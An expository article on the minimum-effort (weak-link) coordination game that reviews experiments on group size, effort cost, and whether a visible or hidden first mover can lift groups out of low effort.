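# First movers in minimum-effort games: whether one visible high choice can lift a group out of low effort

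## The minimum-effort game and how groups end up at low effort

The minimum-effort game, also called the weak-link game, is a model of joint work from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player chooses a level of effort and receives a benefit minus the cost of that effort. The benefit depends on the group minimum, the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses. For example, a book with five chapters by five authors goes to the printer only when the slowest author finishes, so the other four gain nothing by finishing early. Economists are interested in the game because large groups in the laboratory usually sink to the lowest effort, although every member would earn more if all of them chose the highest. If they did, nobody could earn more by switching to a lower effort. Some researchers study whether one player who chooses first, in view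 of the rest, can raise the group's effort.

In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who could catch a stag only if every one of them kept to his task, though each could catch smaller game alone. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, turns this story into a game in which each hunter splits his effort between the stag and rabbits. The smallest effort anyone gives to the stag determines the chance of catching it, and any effort a hunter spends on the stag leaves him less for rabbits. A hunter does best to stay with the stag if he expects all the others to stay, and to hunt rabbits if he expects anyone to leave. The minimum-effort game is this stag hunt with any number of players and several levels of effort.

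The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the same structure in 1983 with a fable about a low-lying island where each islander builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so an islander who builds higher than his lowest neighbour gains no extra safety. Hirshleifer's short correction to that paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection the whole community enjoys. He was fairly hopeful about such islands, because one person's low contribution limits everyone's protection and so each person has a strong reason to do his part. He thought this might explain why communities struck by disaster so often show unusual unselfishness.

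### Why every common effort level is an equilibrium

In the general form of the game each player receives

payoff = a + b × (group minimum) − c × (own effort),

where b is larger than c and c is larger than zero. The constant a is a fixed sum that experimenters add to keep earnings from going negative. Each player gains b when the group minimum rises by one unit, and pays c for one more unit of their own effort. The benefit-cost ratio is b divided by c.

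Suppose everyone has chosen the same effort. A player who alone raises their effort by one unit leaves the minimum unchanged and loses c. A player who alone lowers it by one unit saves c but also lowers the minimum, and so loses b, which is larger than c. Neither change benefits the player, whatever the common level, so every common effort is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because any player above the minimum would gain by lowering their effort to it.

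Every player is better off in the equilibria with higher effort. When all choose effort e, each gets a + (b − c) × e, which grows with e. A group can therefore settle on an equilibrium that is worse for every member than another available one, which economists call coordination failure. The worst case is the low-effort equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the lowest effort and nobody gains by raising theirs alone.

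Players may choose less than the highest effort because of strategic uncertainty, which means they can know the rules and payoffs perfectly and still not know what the others will choose. One more unit of effort costs c for certain, and it earns b only if every other player has chosen at least that level. The extra unit therefore raises a player's expected payoff when the probability that *all* the others have done so is greater than c/b. Goeree and Holt (2005) build their theory of the game on this comparison in *An experimental study of costly coordination*.

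Two sets of numbers recur in the experiments. The milder one comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, and pays 0.60 + 0.20 × (group minimum) − 0.10 × (own effort), in dollars, on efforts from 1 to 7:

| Own effort | Minimum 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
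| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Any outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium. A player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do. A player who chooses 7 earns 60 cents more than that if all the others also choose 7, and 60 cents less if even one of them chooses 1.

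The harsher schedule pays 200 + 6 × (group minimum) − 5 × (own effort), in points, and allows five efforts, from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. The table shows what each effort earns in the best case and in the worst:

| Own effort | Points if nobody chooses less | Points if somebody chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 210 | 150 |
| 20 | 220 | 100 |
| 30 | 230 | 50 |
| 40 | 240 | 0 |

Here a player who chooses 0 effort always earns 200 points. Raising effort from 0 to 40 earns a player 40 more points if everyone does the same, but 200 fewer if even one person stays at 0.

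To choose high effort, a player must think the chance that nobody will hold back is at least the break-even chance, c/b, which is one half under the mild schedule and five-sixths under the harsh one. In a larger group, the player needs more confidence in each of the others. If the others decide independently, and each chooses either the top or the bottom effort, a player under the mild schedule needs to be 50 per cent sure that a single partner will choose the top, but about 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen. Under the harsh schedule, the player needs to be about 94 per cent sure of each of just three. A group of four under the harsh schedule therefore requires roughly the same trust in each person as a group of sixteen under the mild one, so experimenters can use it to produce coordination failure with fewer participants.

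### The experiment of 1990

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the mild schedule with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose simultaneously, without talking. Later researchers compare this simultaneous game with versions in which one player goes first. After each round the experimenters announced the group minimum, and the same people played again. In a few sessions they announced the whole list of choices instead, which according to Crawford seems to have made little difference. A student could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 over a typical two-hour session.

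The students' choices varied widely at first, then fell. Within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had reached effort 1, and 1 was the most common choice in the tenth round of every session. The group minimum fell to 1 sooner, since one person choosing 1 is enough to set it. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that the minimum was 1 in every round after the third in all seven sessions.

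To check that the students had understood the payoff table, Van Huyck and colleagues ran a second treatment in which they changed only the cost of effort. They set it to zero, so that choosing 7 could never leave a player worse off than choosing anything else. In the first round 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. The students could evidently read the table and wanted the higher payoff. They held back in the first treatment because a player who chose a high number would earn less if anyone else chose a low one.

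High effort did not carry over when the experimenters restored its cost. Although 96 per cent of the students had just been choosing 7, their effort fell faster than it had the first time, and 84 per cent of them reached effort 1 within five rounds. The students may not have known how common high effort had been, since they were usually told the group minimum. If each of fifteen people chooses 7 with 96 per cent probability, someone chooses a lower number in nearly half of all rounds.

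For the last treatment the experimenters split some of the large groups into pairs and kept the mild schedule. With fixed partners, 90 per cent of the students reached the top effort within seven rounds, even though they had just come from large groups stuck at the lowest effort. Weber counts 12 of 14 pairs that reached the top. Other students met a new partner every round (random rematching), and their choices showed no clear trend. Crawford thinks only the fixed partners chose partly to influence each other's next choice. A student who plays 7 against a hesitant partner loses a little in that round but may get a higher choice from the same partner in the next. Students who meet a new partner every round don't have this reason to play 7.

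### How one low choice pulls down the rest

Large groups can slide to low effort without ill will and with very little pessimism. If each player has a 10 per cent chance of choosing effort 1 in the first round, out of caution or by mistake, the chance that at least one player does so is about 19 per cent in a pair, 34 per cent in a group of four and 79 per cent in a group of fifteen. The players then learn the group's minimum. Those who chose higher effort have lost money, and they lower their next choices toward that minimum.

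Weber describes a model of this process that builds on later work by Crawford. Players start from a shared expectation, and each departs from it by some personal amount. In every following round, a player moves part of the way from their own last choice to the last group minimum, with some random error that shrinks with experience. Since the minimum is never higher than anyone's choice, the systematic part of the adjustment can only lower choices, and any increase has to come from random error. In a large group, one player's upward error doesn't raise the minimum, while one player's downward error lowers it.

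Crawford makes the same point with a game that has only two efforts, 1 and 2. A player's payoff is twice the group's minimum effort minus the player's own effort, so effort 1 always yields 1, while effort 2 yields 2 if everybody in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise. If a large population plays in random pairs, effort 2 is the better choice as long as more than half of the population picks it, so a few cautious people do no lasting harm. If the whole population plays as one group, everyone choosing effort 2 is still an equilibrium, but a single person at effort 1 destroys it by cutting the payoff of effort 2 from 2 to 0 for everybody else.

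A second set of experiments by the same three researchers suggests that groups sink into low effort because payoffs depend on the minimum, not because players are generally timid. In these experiments, groups of nine had payoffs that depended on their median effort, the middle value, which one person's slip can hardly shift. With minor exceptions, every group settled on the median from its first round. Where a group ended therefore depended on where it started, unlike in the big minimum-effort groups, which all ended up in the same place. The comparison is imperfect because the median game also penalized players for straying from the median in either direction, but the difference in pattern is very large.

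### Group size, effort cost and the potential rule

Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as b exceeds c, whatever the group size and however close c is to b. Equilibrium alone therefore gives no reason to expect higher effort from a pair than from a group of sixteen, or when c is low rather than high. Theorists needed a criterion that depends on group size and c. For two players, one candidate was risk dominance, which compares the losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium. A player loses c by moving up alone from the lower of two neighbouring efforts, and b − c by moving down alone from the higher one. The lower effort is risk-dominant when c is greater than b − c, or equivalently when the benefit-cost ratio b/c is below 2.

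Goeree and Holt extend the idea to more players with a potential function, a single quantity V that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes effort. For this game it is

V = b × (group minimum) − c × (sum of everyone's efforts).

V includes the benefit once but the costs of all n players, so if everyone chooses the same effort e, V equals (b − n × c) × e. V is largest at the top effort when n is below the benefit-cost ratio b/c, and at the bottom effort when n is above it.

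Under the mild schedule the ratio is 2. Groups of 14 to 16 are far above that threshold, and a pair is exactly at it. This fits the behavior of the students who changed partners every round, whose choices drifted in no clear direction. Under the harsh schedule the ratio is 1.2, so not even a pair should reach the top. For a group of four to fall below the threshold at the same cost of effort, each unit of group minimum would have to be worth more than 20 points to each player, but the schedule gives 6.

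Goeree and Holt argue that players need not think about V or try to maximise it. If players keep moving toward choices that pay better, but make random errors, their choices settle where the expected value of V, plus a term that grows with the spread of choices, is highest. Changes in the cost of effort then raise or lower effort by degrees, and a group need not end up at the highest or lowest effort.

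They tested this at the University of Virginia. In each session, ten students played ten rounds in pairs that were randomly redrawn every round. Each student chose any effort between 110 and 170, a range meant to contain no obvious round number to settle on, and received the lower of the pair's two efforts in cents, minus the cost of their own. A unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions (a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4) and three quarters of a cent in three others (a ratio of 1.33). Choices were similar at both costs in the first round but had diverged by the fifth. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost ones. The theory, fitted to these same data, gave 154 and 126. Two longer sessions of twenty rounds showed no further drift toward the ends of the range.

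The researchers ran only one session at each cost with groups of three, but efforts again moved in the direction the rule predicts. At a ratio of 10, efforts rose to the upper limit and stayed there. At a ratio of 2, which is ample for a fixed pair, they fell. The second result is more informative about group size, because adding a third player was enough to put the group on the wrong side of the rule's threshold.

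Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, studied groups of four, the size that many experiments with first movers use. Sixty students at a Los Angeles laboratory each played in five successive groups. Each group stayed together for fifteen rounds at a newly drawn cost of effort. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7. Each unit of the group minimum was worth 1,000, and each unit of effort cost 50, 500, 900, 950 or 990. The ratio of benefit to cost was above four only at the lowest cost, where it was 20. Average effort in the last five rounds was 4.9 at that cost, about two levels short of the top, and 1.06 at the highest cost, an almost complete collapse. Myung and Romero count 60 observations at each cost, but players in a group react to each other, and each average comes from only about 15 groups.

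Groups also settled down faster when effort cost more. At the highest cost, average earnings rose again because players gave up on high effort early and so wasted less effort.

For group size the best overview is Weber's count of where groups stood in the fifth round, which gathers several studies that used variants of the 1990 game:

| Players in group | Number of groups | Minimum at 7 (top) | Minimum at 1 (bottom) |
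|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The steepest drop is between groups of two and groups of three. The potential rule also puts the dividing line there when the ratio is 2, but it holds only loosely. Under the rule, all groups of three should have been moving toward the lowest effort, yet nearly a fifth were at the highest.

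Weber's own experiment, which used the mild schedule with 40 cents subtracted from every cell, shows a more serious gap in the rule. When twelve people started together, the minimum fell to 1 in all five sessions. He then started with two players and slowly added others, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's whole record of minima. Three of the nine groups kept the minimum at 7 as they grew and for at least two rounds with all twelve playing. Three others were at 1 by the time the last player joined, and the remaining three were in between. In another three sessions, the newcomers had not seen the record, and all three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members.

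All these groups of twelve had the same number of players and the same benefit-cost ratio, so the rule does not distinguish between them. They differed in what members had reason to expect of each other. A large group can stay at the highest effort if its members have seen that it is already there, but under the mild schedule it apparently cannot reach that level if it starts without that history. Even the well-informed groups failed about as often as they fully succeeded, though, so a good record helps but does not guarantee success.

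### The contrast with a linear public good

Low effort in this game differs from free-riding, though the two are easy to confuse, as a comparison with the linear public good shows. In a linear public good, every contribution adds the same amount to the common benefit, and a selfish player does best by giving nothing. Suppose four people hold 20 coins each, and every coin put into a common pot pays half a coin to each of the four. If all give everything, each ends up with 40. But a coin in the pot returns only half a coin to the giver, so each player gains by holding back, whatever the others do. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends up with 50.

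The minimum-effort game has no equivalent of those 50 coins. Under the mild schedule, a player who stays at effort 1 while all the others choose 7 gets 70 cents instead of the $1.30 they would get by joining them. Under the harsh schedule, the lone shirker gets 200 points instead of 240. A selfish player who was certain that everyone else would contribute in full would choose the top effort in the minimum-effort game but would still give nothing to the public good. Changing what people believe about each other can therefore be enough to lift a group out of low effort in the minimum-effort game. It would not change a purely selfish player's choice in the public good game, where that player needs different payoffs or some expectation of later reward and punishment.

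Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the two kinds of good in the laboratory, along with a third in which only the largest single contribution counts. They expected, on theoretical grounds, the least free-riding where the smallest contribution decides and the most where the largest does, and their results strongly supported this. These results are compatible with the Texas groups' fall to the lowest effort within three rounds. The Texas students who chose 1 were not free-riding, since they gained nothing from anyone else's higher effort when the group minimum was 1. Harrison and Hirshleifer also had their players move in sequence, so later players did not have to guess what earlier ones would choose, as players in the simultaneous game must.

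## What changes when one player chooses first and is seen

When one player chooses first in view of the others, the payoffs in the minimum-effort game stay the same, and only what players know when they choose changes. How much this helps depends on whether the others then choose in turn or simultaneously. If they choose in turn, game theory predicts that everyone will choose the highest effort. If they choose simultaneously, every common effort level is still possible, and the result depends on what the followers believe about one another.

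### When every player moves in turn

Suppose four players choose one after another, each seeing all the earlier choices. Under the mild schedule, each player earns 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum effort and pays 10 cents for each unit of his own effort. Economists solve such a game by backward induction, working out what the last player will do in every situation he could face, then what the player before him will do knowing this, and so on back to the first move.

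The fourth player sees three efforts, and only the lowest of them, m, matters to him. As in the simultaneous game, he earns less by going above or below m, so he chooses m.

The third player can predict this. If she chooses an effort x no higher than the lowest she has seen, the fourth player will match her, the group minimum will be x, and she will earn 0.60 + 0.10 × x. Her earnings rise with x, so she matches the lowest effort before her. She goes no higher because she can't raise the minimum above an effort someone has already chosen. The second player reasons about the third and fourth in the same way.

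No earlier choice limits the first player. Whatever x she picks, the other three will match it, and she will earn $0.60 + $0.10 × x, so she picks 7 and everyone earns $1.30. Under the harsh schedule, by the same reasoning, she earns 200 + x points, so she picks 40 and everyone earns 240.

This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of plans that are best replies at every point the game could reach, even points it never reaches. The game also has worse Nash equilibria. For example, if all four players plan to choose 1 whatever they see, nobody gains by changing plans alone. But the fourth player would then choose 1 even after watching the other three choose 7, and would earn 70 cents instead of $1.30. Subgame perfection excludes plans like this, which a player would abandon if the game reached that point.

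The backward-induction argument holds for any number of players and any benefit-cost ratio above 1. For a group of sixteen, it predicts the highest effort under either schedule, while the potential rule, which compares that ratio with group size, predicts the lowest.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches the same result for two people whose joint system is only as reliable as the lower of their efforts. The two value reliability differently, and they end at the level that suits the one who values it less. Varian notes that Hirshleifer had already used the argument in 1983 to defend the highest equilibrium as the reasonable outcome. The argument is a weak defence of high effort in the simultaneous game, because players there cannot see each other's choices before making their own, and the large groups in Texas clearly did not reason their way to the highest effort.

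When contributions add up, moving in turn has the opposite effect. Varian shows that the first mover may give nothing and leave the other to make up the shortfall, so the total is the same as or lower than if both had chosen at once. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment with pairs, also found lower totals when players moved in turn, though some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have earned them the most. In a minimum-effort game nobody can make up for a low first choice, so the first mover cannot gain by leaving the work to others.

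Backward induction requires each player to be sure that everyone still to move will choose the effort with the highest payoff. Game theory notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare call this sequential rationality, and the players must also know it of each other. Small doubts can change the first player's best choice. Suppose each later player has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the bottom effort, by mistake or out of caution. With three players still to move, the chance that none of them does so is about 73 per cent. The first player should still choose 7 under the mild schedule, where she needs a chance of only one half to break even, but she should choose 0 under the harsh schedule, where she needs five-sixths. Even under the mild schedule, the top effort is no longer her best choice once seven players are still to move.

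### One leader, then everyone else at once

One player now chooses first, and the other three see that choice and then choose simultaneously. If the leader picks 7, each follower knows that the leader will not hold the minimum down, but he still has to guess what the other two followers will do. The three followers are in effect playing a minimum-effort game among themselves, so every common effort from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium. If the leader picks 3, only common efforts of 1, 2 and 3 are equilibria.

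Backward induction does not give a single answer, because the leader's best choice depends on which of these equilibria she expects. If the followers plan to match a 7 and to choose 1 after anything lower, she should choose 7. If they plan to choose 1 whatever she does, she should choose 1. Both are subgame-perfect equilibria. Any effort e in between can also be the leader's choice in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because if the followers match her up to e and go no higher, she does best to choose e.

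A leader can benefit from choosing more effort than her followers, which no player does in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the followers would choose 5 after a 7, and 1 after anything lower. The leader then earns 90 cents by choosing 7 and 70 cents by choosing 1. Two of her seven units of effort add nothing to the group minimum, but only a choice of 7 gets the others to 5.

In a group of two, having one player lead makes the game fully sequential, and the follower matches the choice she sees. In any larger group, all the lower equilibria return if the last two players choose without seeing each other's choices, however many others have moved in turn before them. Chen and Deb (2016), in *To Join or Not to Join*, study the question more generally in a sequential game with two actions and a tipping point, and work out what players must be able to observe about earlier moves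 for the efficient outcome to be the only equilibrium.

### Why a visible first choice might help anyway

A follower who has seen the leader's choice has one fewer person to guess about, which in a group of four leaves two people instead of three. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, base their theory of leadership on this reduction in strategic uncertainty, and then consider what other effects a leader's choice might have.

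The leader's choice may serve as a focal point, an option people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. All the followers see the same number, and each knows that the others have seen it. They have seven equilibria to choose from and cannot talk, so the leader's number is an obvious one to settle on. This can work without the leader committing to her number, since a suggestion also gives everyone the same number to think about.

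The leader's choice may also be a signal. If even one follower chooses 1, a leader who chooses 7 loses 60 cents compared with choosing 1, so her choice is some evidence about how she expects people like herself to behave. Suppose a player thinks his group is equally likely to be bold, with each member choosing 7 with a probability of 95 per cent, or timid, with each choosing 7 half the time. Before he sees anything, the chance that all three others choose 7 is about 49 per cent, just short of what he needs under the mild schedule. If he knew that the leader had chosen 7 but learned nothing about the other two from it, the chance that they both choose 7 would be 58 per cent. But seeing the leader choose 7 also makes a bold group more likely, provided she is no bolder than the others, and that raises the chance to 68 per cent. This is enough for him to choose 7 under the mild schedule, but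 far too low under the harsh one.

Li (2007) points out in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* that when the same people play repeatedly, a first mover can also accept a loss in one round to show what she will do in the next. A leader who meets new people every round cannot send that signal.

Followers may also choose high effort out of reciprocity, to repay someone who took a risk for the group. This requires less sacrifice than in a linear public good game, where repaying a generous leader always costs the follower money. In a minimum-effort game, a follower earns more by matching the leader, as long as the other followers match her too.

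### What the players believe

Cartwright and colleagues turn these ideas into a model of beliefs. A player in a simultaneous game thinks that each of the others will, independently, choose at least k with probability F(k). The chance that all n − 1 of them do so is

M(k) = F(k)ⁿ⁻¹.

Raising effort from k − 1 to k increases a player's expected payoff when M(k) is above the break-even chance, c/b, so anything that raises M(k) favours higher effort.

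They then make three assumptions. First, a player expects each of the others to choose at least as high in a smaller group as in a larger one. Second, for any effort up to L, a follower who has seen the leader choose L thinks each remaining player is at least as likely to reach that effort as in a simultaneous game with one player fewer. Third, followers react to the leader's number and not to who she is, so the leader forecasts each follower's choice as another follower would after seeing the same number.

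The paper's Proposition 1 follows from the assumptions about group size and about followers. It compares a follower in a group of four with the same person in a simultaneous group of three. If he would have chosen less than the leader's number in the group of three, he will choose at least that much as a follower. If he would have chosen the leader's number or more, he will now choose exactly the leader's number. Someone who would have played 6 thus drops to 3 behind a leader who chose 3, whereas a high choice by the leader can only help.

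Under Proposition 2, the leader will choose at least as much as she would have chosen in the simultaneous game with the full group. The three assumptions are not quite enough to establish this, because they compare beliefs with and without a leader, not beliefs after different choices by the leader. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, give a counterexample under the harsh schedule. A player believes there is an 85 per cent chance that everyone else will choose at least 20, and that nobody will go higher. In the simultaneous game her best choice is 20, which gives her 202 points on average. As leader, she thinks that choosing 20 would raise that chance to 90 per cent, while choosing 10 would give a 99 per cent chance that all the others choose at least 10. She therefore expects 208 points from leading with 20 and 209.4 from leading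 with 10, so she chooses 10.

A leader may well hold these beliefs, thinking that a modest example is easier to follow. To rule them out, Dong and colleagues assume that a higher choice by the leader never makes followers less likely to reach any given level of effort. Under that assumption, they show that the group minimum cannot be lower with a leader than in the simultaneous game.

Dong and colleagues' model also separates the effect of a focal point from the effect of reduced uncertainty, by adding a leader who only suggests an effort and then chooses at the same time as everyone else. A suggestion gives followers a focal point, but each follower must still guess what n − 1 people will choose. After a binding choice, each must guess about only n − 2, because the leader's effort is already known. Dong and colleagues assume that a binding choice is at least as strong a focal point as a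 suggestion, and conclude that followers will choose at least as much effort after it. They make no such prediction for leaders. Suppose followers would respond to a high number with a medium effort and to a medium number with a low one. A leader who only suggests could then name the highest effort and choose a medium one, while a leader whose number is binding might do best to choose the lowest.

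These results show the direction of a leader's effect but not its size. If a leader raises the probability each follower assigns to another follower choosing the top from 50 to 60 per cent, every assumption is satisfied. In a group of four, each follower would then put the chance that both other followers choose the top at 36 per cent, and would still choose the bottom under either schedule.

### How much trust each player needs

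If each of the other players can choose only the top or the bottom effort, independently of the rest, the break-even chances that all of them choose the top are still one half under the mild schedule and five-sixths under the harsh one. In a simultaneous group of four, each of the three others must then choose the top with a probability of at least the cube root of these chances, about 0.79 and 0.94. A follower who has seen the leader choose the top is unsure of only two players, so the required probabilities fall to the square roots, about 0.71 and 0.91. The table gives the probability required of each unseen player for groups of other sizes.

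| Players in group | Mild: simultaneous, or as leader | Mild: follower after a top choice | Harsh: simultaneous, or as leader | Harsh: follower after a top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | none | 0.833 | none |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.913 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.941 | 0.913 |
| 6 | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| 16 | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.987 |

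A follower needs the same trust as a player in a simultaneous group with one member fewer. This helps a lot in a group of three, where he has only one person left to guess about. In a group of four, he is as secure as a member of a simultaneous group of three, and such groups often fail too. In a group of sixteen under the mild schedule, the required trust falls by only about a third of a percentage point. A leader who lifts a large group must therefore do so almost entirely through the focal point, signalling or reciprocity.

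Even mild reciprocity could matter a good deal. If a follower under the harsh schedule values the leader's gains at a fifth of his own, a unit of group minimum is worth 7.2 points to him instead of 6, and the trust he needs in each of the two other followers drops from 0.91 to 0.83. That drop is nearly three times the drop from 0.94 to 0.91 that came from seeing the leader's choice.

The calculation assumes that followers choose independently of one another, which probably makes large groups look worse than they are. If people in a group tend to be bold or timid together, a player who is confident about one of them has reason to be confident about the rest, so group size matters less.

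### The leader's own risk

The leader chooses before seeing anyone else's choice, so she faces n − 1 unknown players, just as a player in the simultaneous game does, and the two share a column in the table. Suppose everyone in a group of four, under the mild schedule, thinks each of the others will choose 7 with a probability of 75 per cent and will otherwise choose 1. A player in the simultaneous game who picks 7 expects about 61 cents, less than the 70 cents she is sure of at effort 1. A follower who has seen the leader pick 7 expects about 78 cents from doing the same, so she chooses 7 too. But if the leader thinks her example won't make the followers any likelier to choose 7, she expects only 61 cents from choosing it and stays at 1.

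She gains by leading only if her choice changes theirs. In this example it would, because every follower with these beliefs chooses 7 once she has, so she can safely choose 7 if she knows what they believe. If her choice helps only by leaving each follower with one fewer unknown player, it lifts the group only when trust is in a narrow range, between 0.71 and 0.79. Below that range, followers stay at the lowest effort even after she chooses 7, and above it the group would not have needed a leader. In a group of sixteen the range is 0.952 to 0.955. Members of a real group will also differ in how much they trust each other, and a single follower whose trust is too low is enough to cost the leader her 60 cents.

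Under the mild schedule, a leader can gain even if her followers only partly match her. If she chooses 7 and the lowest follower chooses 4, she earns 70 cents, the same as if everyone had stayed at 1, and she earns more if the lowest follower chooses above 4. Under the harsh schedule, partial success leaves her worse off. A leader who chooses 40 and whose lowest follower chooses 30 gets 180 points, 20 fewer than if she had done nothing. Cartwright and colleagues note that their assumptions leave open whether a leader chooses more or less than she would in a simultaneous game with one player fewer. It depends on whether she expects her example to raise the others' choices enough to make up for having one more person's choice to guess.

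Cartwright and colleagues also ask who would volunteer to lead if anyone could. A player volunteers if she expects to earn at least as much by leading as by following someone else. Players who plan to choose 1 regardless earn 70 cents whether they lead or follow, so they may volunteer, and if one of them leads, the group is stuck at 1. Others volunteer because they trust the followers more than they trust another leader. Suppose a player thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that all the followers will match a 7, and a 90 per cent chance that any other leader would choose 1. She expects to earn at least $1.18 by leading with 7 and at most 76 cents by following. They therefore expected volunteers to do better than leaders picked at random.

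## Two and three players: whether the first move has to be seen

If followers cannot see what the first mover chose, each still has to guess everyone else's choice, as in the simultaneous game. A hidden first move can therefore raise effort only by changing what the players expect of one another. Experimenters have tested this with groups of three. In earlier experiments with pairs, one player did learn something about the other before choosing.

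### Pairs

With two players, a visible first choice should determine the outcome, since the follower does best to match it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's results fitted this theory closely when players chose in sequence. Players got only part of the way to the predicted result when they made sealed bids at the same time, which Harrison and Hirshleifer considered the harder condition. But two people who keep playing together usually reach the top effort even when neither moves first, so a first mover has little to add.

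Pairs who meet only once do much worse. Duffy and Feltovich studied such pairs in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2000, final version 2002), using a stag hunt with two effort levels. A player who chose low effort got 55 points whatever the partner did. A player who chose high effort got 70 if the partner did the same and 10 if not. Each point gave a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar. High effort has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to choose it too. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.33, so by the potential rule even a pair should drift to low effort.

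Duffy and Feltovich compared three conditions, with three sessions of each. In each session, twenty students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds, never with the same partner twice. In the control condition, players knew nothing about their partners. In the message condition, one randomly drawn member of each pair told the other which effort she intended to choose, but was free to choose differently. In the observation condition, one member of each pair learned what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner. Nobody in any condition saw a partner's current choice.

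| Condition | Players choosing high effort | Pairs choosing the same effort | Payoff efficiency (0 = worst, 1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61% | 51% | 0.45 |
| Past choice seen | 76% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Message | 84% | 84% | 0.80 |

High effort became rarer over the ten rounds in the control condition and more common in the other two. But with three sessions per condition, few of the differences are statistically significant. Messages clearly raised matching and earnings above the control. The results for observation fell between those for the control and messages, and Duffy and Feltovich could not distinguish them from either.

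Their breakdown of choices shows why seeing a partner's past choice helped less than receiving a message. Players who announced high effort chose it 92 per cent of the time, and players whose last choice was high repeated it 87 per cent of the time, both above the 75 per cent a partner needs. After a "high" message, 98 per cent of partners chose high effort, compared with 83 per cent after a high past choice. The gap was wider when the message or past choice was low. Only 13 per cent chose high effort after a "low" message, but 56 per cent did so after seeing a low past choice, and they lost about 20 points on average as a result.

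Being watched also seems to have changed behaviour little. In the control condition, where nobody saw anything, players who had chosen high effort repeated it 81 per cent of the time. Observation mostly helped players identify partners who were already inclined to high effort.

Duffy and Feltovich expected messages to do well in the stag hunt, because a player who means to choose low effort gains nothing by claiming otherwise. The same students also played the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. In that game, past choices predicted behaviour better than messages did.

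### A first move that nobody sees

Groups of three are a more useful test than fixed pairs, because some trios reach the top effort by themselves and many do not. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, had groups of three play the minimum-effort game on the mild schedule. In one condition the players chose simultaneously. In the other they chose one after another, in an order they all knew, but without seeing the earlier choices. The groups and the first mover stayed the same throughout, and the players learned the results after each round.

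Weber and colleagues state that the players knew the first moves were unobservable, and Li, who repeated the experiment, describes it the same way. Because the choices were hidden, backward induction cannot rule out any of the seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort. Later writers sometimes describe the experiment as if the choices were visible. Cartwright and colleagues count it as evidence on leadership by example and reason that everyone choosing the top effort is its only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would be right if later players saw the earlier choices.

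Under standard theory, then, the order should have made no difference. The researchers had reason to expect that it would, and *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) traces that reason to an experiment that Cooper and others published in 1993. Cooper's subjects played a "battle of the sexes", a game in which two people want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. When both chose at once, they often failed to coordinate. When they knew that one of them had chosen first, pairs tended to settle on the outcome the first mover preferred, even though the second had not seen the choice.

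Weber and colleagues called their explanation virtual observability. The idea is that people who know someone has already moved behave much as if they had seen the move. As a rule for predicting play, it runs as follows:

1. Take the game with its hidden moves, and keep the order in which people choose.
2. Pretend that everyone can see the earlier moves, and solve that game by backward induction.
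3. Check whether the solution is also an equilibrium of the real game, where the moves are hidden.
4. If it is, expect the players to choose it. If it is not, expect the order to make no difference.

The pretend version of the minimum-effort game has one solution, in which everybody chooses 7. This is also an equilibrium of the real game, so the rule predicts 7 for any group whose members know they are choosing in order.

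The battle of the sexes could not show whether this explanation was right, because players may think that going first entitles someone to their preferred outcome, and settle on that outcome without imagining that they have seen the first move. The minimum-effort game removes this possibility because all the players prefer the same equilibrium.

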